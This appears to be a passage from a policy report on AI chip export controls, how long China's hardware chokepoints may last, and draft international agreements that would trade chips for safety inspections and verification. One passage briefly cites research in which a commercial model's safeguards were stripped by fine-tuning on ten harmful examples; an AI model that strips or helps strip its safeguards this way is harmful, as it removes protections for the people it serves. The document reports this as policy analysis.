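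Smuggling makes access to chips less conditional, but it does much less to reduce the buyer's dependence on them. The buyer pays more and gets no official support, but keeps writing software for Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's.

### Models that anyone can download

Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best closed models by about four months. The gap was similar at the start of 2025. Egan (2025) notes in the CNAS study *Global Compute and National Security* that DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and that the two models performed about equally well.

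Four months could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against newly discovered attacks, but hardly at all to a company that translates manuals. Switching models takes some work, but a developer that cuts off an ordinary customer can't demand much in return for restoring access. The customer still needs chips to run an open-weight model, so these models reduce its dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic more than its dependence on Nvidia.

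Better algorithms also weaken restrictions on chips. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. If one country has r times as much compute as another and both use equally good methods, the second should reach the same ability later by

delay = 8 × log₂(r) months

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, which implies that China should lag by 22 months. The observed lag is far shorter, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

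Several factors probably explain this. Repeating an advance takes fewer resources than making it first, and a developer can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. American compute is split among several developers, who use much of it to serve customers. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the trailing models are. The formula is best read as giving a rough upper limit on the delay, about eight months if a rival's compute is halved.

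Even developers known for their efficiency want more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips and had never been money.

### Leaving American suppliers

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. That decision was fairly clearly connected to Khan's loss of his account.

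The link to the Khan case is weaker elsewhere in Europe. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to move its civil servants off Microsoft Office in April 2024. The Dutch parliament called for less reliance on American cloud companies in March 2025, two months before the news about Khan. Denmark's digital ministry announced a similar move that June, but President Trump's claim to Greenland had given Danes another reason. The Khan case probably sped up decisions that European governments were already considering.

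These plans began before the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. In April, Chatham House had already linked the growth of national AI projects to American unpredictability and advised middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. The suspension also didn't cause an obvious break between governments. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The order may have had more effect on companies, which can keep a second model ready without announcing it.

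Changing email software is also much easier than replacing AI chips, and governments have announced far more AI computing capacity than they have built. In February 2025 the European Union said it would help pay for four or five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The largest machine it opened that year, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. The gigafactories, if finished, would probably still depend on American chip designs.

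The Gulf states want computing power on their own soil, but they are buying it from American companies. The first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2026, was to provide 200 megawatts, 4% of the announced 5 gigawatts. The Emirates are more independent in models. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an open model based on one from China's Alibaba, though they ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras.

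Asian governments have made similar choices. South Korea is paying for national AI models, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and companies. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The US government had warned the week before that using those chips could break US export rules.

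Chips on a country's own soil are harder for the US government to cut off than rented ones, but the owner will need American designs again when those chips become obsolete.

### Sell more, sell less, or stop changing the rules?

Some American officials and executives think that selling widely preserves influence, because foreign developers get used to Nvidia's software and Huawei loses revenue that it could spend on better chips. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told reporters in March 2026 that President Trump wanted American firms to compete abroad and "not concede those markets unnecessarily". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 sales as strengthening the American technology ecosystem. Egan proposes a narrower version, in which the United States would supply its partners generously, keep the most powerful systems at home or with close allies, and tighten the controls on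 China.

The opposing view is that sales to China give away the advantage. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, so the controls should stay. If Chinese factories can't meet demand, an American chip adds to China's compute instead of displacing a Huawei chip. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's whole expected output for 2026.

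Chinese developers can't become dependent on American chips if their own government limits how many they can use, which is a serious problem for those who want to sell more to China. IFP points out that Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip even before Washington allowed the H200. Supporters of restriction, for their part, have to explain why the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed small despite a large gap in compute.

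Chatham House thinks frequent policy changes have combined the disadvantages of both approaches, because allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan can't plan around American rules. Confusion within the US government makes this worse. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion. Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

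Sales figures don't yet show much damage from this unpredictability, but they are a poor test while chips are scarce. Customers who no longer trust American suppliers may stay in the queue because they have no better alternative. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the order backlog was large enough to prevent any effect on total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

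Better evidence may come soon. If Beijing lifted its import limits, Huawei's orders would show whether American chips displace Chinese ones. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, the American chips would be adding to China's total supply, as McGuire's argument implies.

Once Huawei's stock of foreign memory runs out, Chinese developers should fall further behind in compute during 2027 and 2028 unless they find other supplies. That will test the case for restriction. If their models still trail by about four months, the controls are producing little of the lead that justifies them, while a growing gap between the models would support keeping the controls.

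Researchers could test the argument about unpredictability by comparing buyers' reactions to sudden reversals with their reactions to strict but stable controls. Contracts would probably change before sales did. A data-centre company that starts paying for a second supplier, or for the right to cancel if American rules change, has lost some confidence even if it is still buying Nvidia's chips.

For now, selling more chips to China looks like a poor way to gain influence over it. The argument for selling is much stronger for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which have no chip company of their own like Huawei to protect. The claim that inconsistency does more harm than either selling or restricting sales is plausible for those countries, but nobody has measured it.

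### How long might each chokepoint last?

The dates below are judgements, not results from a model. A chokepoint counts as over when China can meet most of its own needs with a reasonably good substitute. Each range is meant to have about an 80% chance of including the true date.

| Chokepoint | Most likely end | Range |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 2030 | 2028–2034 |
| AI chip design and software | 2031 | 2028–2037 |
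| Advanced fabrication | 2033 | 2029–2040 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 2034 | 2030–2042 |

Memory comes first because Chinese firms are already expanding production. Futurum's 2028 forecast is possible, but Epoch AI's figures suggest China will still be short of memory then. For chip design, Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei might become "reasonably good" without catching up, particularly for running models, where it can connect thousands of weaker chips into one system.

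Lithography is the hardest to predict. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which generated the light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, although China can learn from ASML's work and hire some of its former engineers. China could become independent in fabrication a little sooner, because its foundries can still get more out of older machines, at a higher cost.

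Access to the best models doesn't belong in the table because substitutes already exist. A developer can expect to offer something unavailable elsewhere for about four months, or perhaps a year for abilities that open-weight developers find hard to copy. Developers therefore have to renew their control over supply with each release.

Other countries may depend on American chips for longer than China does. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so it has few chips to export, and Nvidia's main rivals, such as AMD and Google, are also American. Europe took six years from approving the Ariane rocket to flying it, and India built its PARAM supercomputer faster only because it used processors that anyone could buy. A country starting now on its own advanced AI chips can't get the parts as easily. Its best hope of an earlier alternative is for Beijing to export Huawei chips while Chinese companies are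 still short of them, to win customers who would otherwise accept American conditions.

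## What would an agreement that ties AI supply to safety rules contain?

No government has publicly made chip sales conditional on safety testing, but since 2023 researchers have drafted several agreements that would. Their basic plan is to give chips or computing power to states that accept safety rules, and less or none to states that refuse. The drafts differ most on whether China should be a founding member and how much AI development members could still do.

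Negotiators would have little time. Belfield points out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before it had a model inspection agreement. If China can make reasonably good AI chips by about 2031, the offer of chips will lose much of its value to China in less than half that time.

### Who joins, and on what terms?

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify governments instead of companies. The UN's aviation agency already audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short. The proposed organisation would do something similar for civilian AI.

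*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement whose members would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits, and keep chips and cloud computing from states that would undercut the first two commitments. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a state import large numbers of the best chips only if it followed the safety rules of an international AI agency. A more drastic draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to control it.

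| | Certification of governments | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any state whose regulation passes an audit | The United States and its allies, then most willing states | Chip-producing allies, then states that pass inspection | The United States and China, then all states |
| What members must do | Regulate civilian AI to an international standard | Regulate the most capable models and share the benefits | Regulate the largest training runs and track chips | Ban large training runs and restrict AI research |
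| What they gain | Trade with other certified states | Chips, models and aid | Bulk imports of the best chips | Chips under international monitoring |
| What outsiders lose | AI hardware, and customers for products made with AI | Chips, large-scale cloud computing and risky models | Bulk imports of the best chips | Chips and chip-making equipment |
| Who checks | An international organisation | International experts, other members and intelligence agencies | An international AI agency | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |

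A club of suppliers would be the easiest to start, because its members already coordinate their export controls. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. But such a club would mostly bind countries that couldn't build the most dangerous systems anyway. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his framework unless China joined. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of Chinese anger over the chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

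The proposed duties vary widely. O'Keefe suggests testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release and letting each country regulate models without such abilities under its own law. Belfield would start by requiring reports to the government on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and might later require approval in advance. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because these reduce the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year and would gradually weaken a fixed limit.

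As a penalty, certified states in Trager's scheme would refuse to import products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. This would give countries that buy chips some power over the countries that sell them, because the buyers could refuse American AI products if the United States lost its certificate. But customs officers can't easily tell whether someone designed a car part with uncertified AI. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up a similar ban on goods made with CFCs because those goods were also hard to identify.

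The draft on superintelligence presumes that members will refuse to sell chips to outsiders, but its articles don't stop outsiders from renting computing power in a member country, where inspectors would monitor the chips. The draft's notes mention a ban on such rentals, and on outsiders' use of AI models, as a further step. Allowing rentals gives outsiders less reason to join, but also less reason to buy smuggled chips, which nobody would be monitoring.

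In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that when any kind of restriction keeps people from getting AI through monitored channels, they will turn to unmonitored ones. He would make safety a condition of chip exports and have regional authorities use a chip's own signed reports to confirm what it is running, a process called attestation. Countries could still download and adapt open-weight models, but they would run them on chips that an inspector can check.

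An importing country would probably trust inspectors from its own region more than American ones. But neighbours who all want chips may be lenient with each other, so a supplier would want a way to recheck their inspections.

### What could inspectors check?

The agreement would start with a register of chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin one. Each sale or move would add an entry, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip.

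Inspectors can check part of the register from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from a computer nearer the server.

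Finding out what the chips are doing requires access to the data centre. The draft on superintelligence lists cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's declaration of each job. Inspectors could rerun some declared jobs to check the results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model needs much faster connections than running one, so with slow connections a hospital could still use an existing model, but training a new one would be very hard.

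Chips could enforce some limits themselves. A chip might need a new digital licence every few weeks and slow down or stop without one. It might also block a very large job until several parties had approved it.

These methods are at very different stages of development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and whether the use is forbidden. These checks could be in place in about a year. BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out, and they could later help monitor an international agreement.

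A treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence, because a government that signed it may be helping to cheat. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. But engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices these methods would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists much the same gaps. Treaty proposals rely on chips that measure their own computation, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware. None of these is yet reliable enough for governments to use.

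Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can resist a state cheating in secret, and more time to manufacture them or refit old ones. Until then, they would keep inspectors on site.

The hardest problem is finding undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and concludes that inspectors could control declared sites and newly made chips, in the worst case by cutting the power or halting production. Small hidden sites would be the first to escape detection. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years.

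Existing records would only partly show where AI chips are and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that located the data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and it could link many more chips to their owners. Still, the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions of chips remain unknown.

Most proposals in the comparison also contain little about supply. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips. The other five give more detail on how to catch a violator than on why a reluctant state would join.

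### A country that wants 100,000 chips

Suppose a mid-sized country wants 100,000 H100s, about as many as a middle-tier government could have imported under the AI Diffusion Rule after signing an arrangement with Washington. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000, so the order would cost about $3 billion. The agreement in this example combines clauses from the proposals, but its delivery schedule is invented. The country would get 25,000 chips at the start and the other 75,000 after a year of satisfactory inspections.

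Before the first delivery it would have to:

- pass a law requiring developers to report very large training runs and test the resulting models for dangerous abilities;
- set security standards for data centres and ban the resale of chips without permission;
- give international inspectors the right to enter the data centres and see their records;
- register every chip's serial number, location and connections within 120 days, and update the register every 90 days.

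The country would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The last two duties come from the draft on superintelligence, under which broken chips also count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. If 3% of its 100,000 chips failed each year, the country would have to account for 3,000 broken ones.

Inspectors could catch a large diversion without checking every chip. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were missing, a random check of 300 entries in the register would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This supports Belfield's view that random audits would probably be enough, since a large training run needs many chips. But the draft on superintelligence requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to check about 17,000 entries to have the same chance of detecting 16 missing chips.

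The rules on use would affect the country far more than the paperwork. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in about twelve days. The draft on superintelligence would let the country run existing models, but any training would reach the limit within three hours. The Secure Chips Agreement would let it train a very large model if it reported and tested the model. A government that wants better public services might accept either agreement, but one that wants a national competitor to OpenAI would accept only the Secure Chips Agreement.

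Suppose that, in the second year, an audit can't account for 1,000 chips. Under the draft on superintelligence, the country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a formal complaint and five days to explain, for example, that the chips were in a repair shop. If the explanation didn't satisfy the complaining state, it could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the inspection was approved, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

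The proposals differ on how to respond to a violation. Belfield would stop the country's imports until it complied again. O'Keefe would rely on inspections and pressure from other members, with expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and models as the final penalty. The draft on superintelligence allows extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres.

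If 1,000 chips were missing, delaying the next delivery would be the most believable of these penalties. It would do the supplier little harm, and the country could end the delay by finding the chips or paying for tighter controls. Few governments would bomb a data centre over missing chips, so an agreement with only severe penalties would probably leave most violations unpunished.

### Would the suppliers obey their own rules?

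The United States would be asking other countries to accept tests that it hardly requires at home. Belfield expects such an agreement to draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which critics say divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not.

All four agreements address this partly by applying their safety rules to suppliers as well, but enforcement is difficult. In the draft agreement on superintelligence, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that must agree unanimously to order a challenge inspection. As written, either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote.

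The draft gives each power other ways to watch its rival. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, wherever it took place, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence agencies. These provisions protect the two powers from each other much better than they protect everyone else.

Military systems are another problem. O'Keefe warns that governments may find it harder to regulate AI they develop themselves than AI from private companies, and may be lenient towards a national champion. The draft would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites. Governments might refuse to sign without that concession, but it would apply to some of the data centres that other states worry about most.

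### What would poorer countries get?

A country that accepts inspections in return for chips may become more dependent on the supplier as its hospitals, schools and businesses come to rely on the chips. Many countries would start from a weak position. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries.

O'Keefe proposes benefit-sharing, under which the countries that gain most from AI would have to help other members, especially poorer ones, through cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing power, training or cash. He wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what they need. He admits that the IAEA's programmes disappointed many developing countries, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

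These benefits protect the recipient to different degrees. A supplier can cut off access to a model in minutes, but it can't take back a nurse's training or a new power line. For most poor countries, training and infrastructure would be a better guarantee than another promise of supply. They would also create little danger if the country later left the agreement. But skills and electricity are less useful without models and computing power, which the country would still have to get from somewhere. Someone would also have to pay, and O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have often struggled for money.

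Requiring the supplier to keep selling would address a different fear, that a country could follow every rule and still lose its supply of chips. The Secure Chips Agreement allows exports to compliant states but doesn't oblige anyone to sell. The draft on superintelligence presumes that sales between members will be approved, but the United States and China could each veto a sale. A compliant country might therefore lose a delivery because of a dispute over tariffs.

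A better clause would let suppliers stop deliveries only after an independent panel had found a safety violation, and would exclude disputes over taxes or trade. It could also require several months' notice, except in an emergency. Such a clause would make compliance more worthwhile, but a supplier could still claim an emergency or simply break the agreement, and the country might be left without chips even if it won its case. Even a supplier that keeps its word can promise only an export licence, which doesn't give the country priority on Nvidia's waiting list. To guarantee delivery, the supplier's government would have to reserve chips or computing power in advance.

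### Too many harmless uses?

A strict agreement could burden hospitals, banks and film studios, which all use AI chips, in order to prevent a few dangerous projects. This is less of a problem with controls on highly enriched uranium, because most people have no peaceful use for it.

Limiting the rules to the best chips and largest clusters removes much of this burden. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the best AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Very few individuals own even 16 H100s. The main burden would fall on large data centres with harmless customers, which would have to admit inspectors while protecting their customers' secrets.

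The size of a training run is also an imperfect measure of danger. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. No limit on large training runs would cover that. An agreement could still require tests before a model's release, but once people have copies of the weights, inspectors can't check what everyone does with them. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous.

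### Taking the chips and leaving

A country could follow the rules until the last delivery and then expel the inspectors. O'Keefe treats this as a central problem for benefit-sharing, because the more useful the shared chips and models are, the more capability a state keeps if it leaves the agreement.

The draft on superintelligence requires a country to give a year's notice before withdrawing, and to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during that year. This would work for a government leaving over the cost of inspections, but one leaving to build a forbidden system would have strong reason to refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions.

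As Belfield argues, a country can't keep up with the leaders for long using old chips. That is much less reassuring about safety, because old chips don't become less dangerous. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, then two years from now 50,000 stolen chips will be able to do what takes 450,000 today.

Delivering chips in stages limits how many a country can take. Keeping the chips in a third country limits the supplier's loss further, but the recipient then has to trust the host country as well as the supplier. Scher and colleagues also suggest using chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences.

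If such a lock let any one party refuse renewal, the United States could shut down the chips of a country that had done nothing wrong. Requiring three of five parties to agree to a shutdown would better protect that country from the United States, but a violator could then keep its chips running with the support of any three. Either version would need a lock that a determined government couldn't remove, and no one has yet shown that one is possible.
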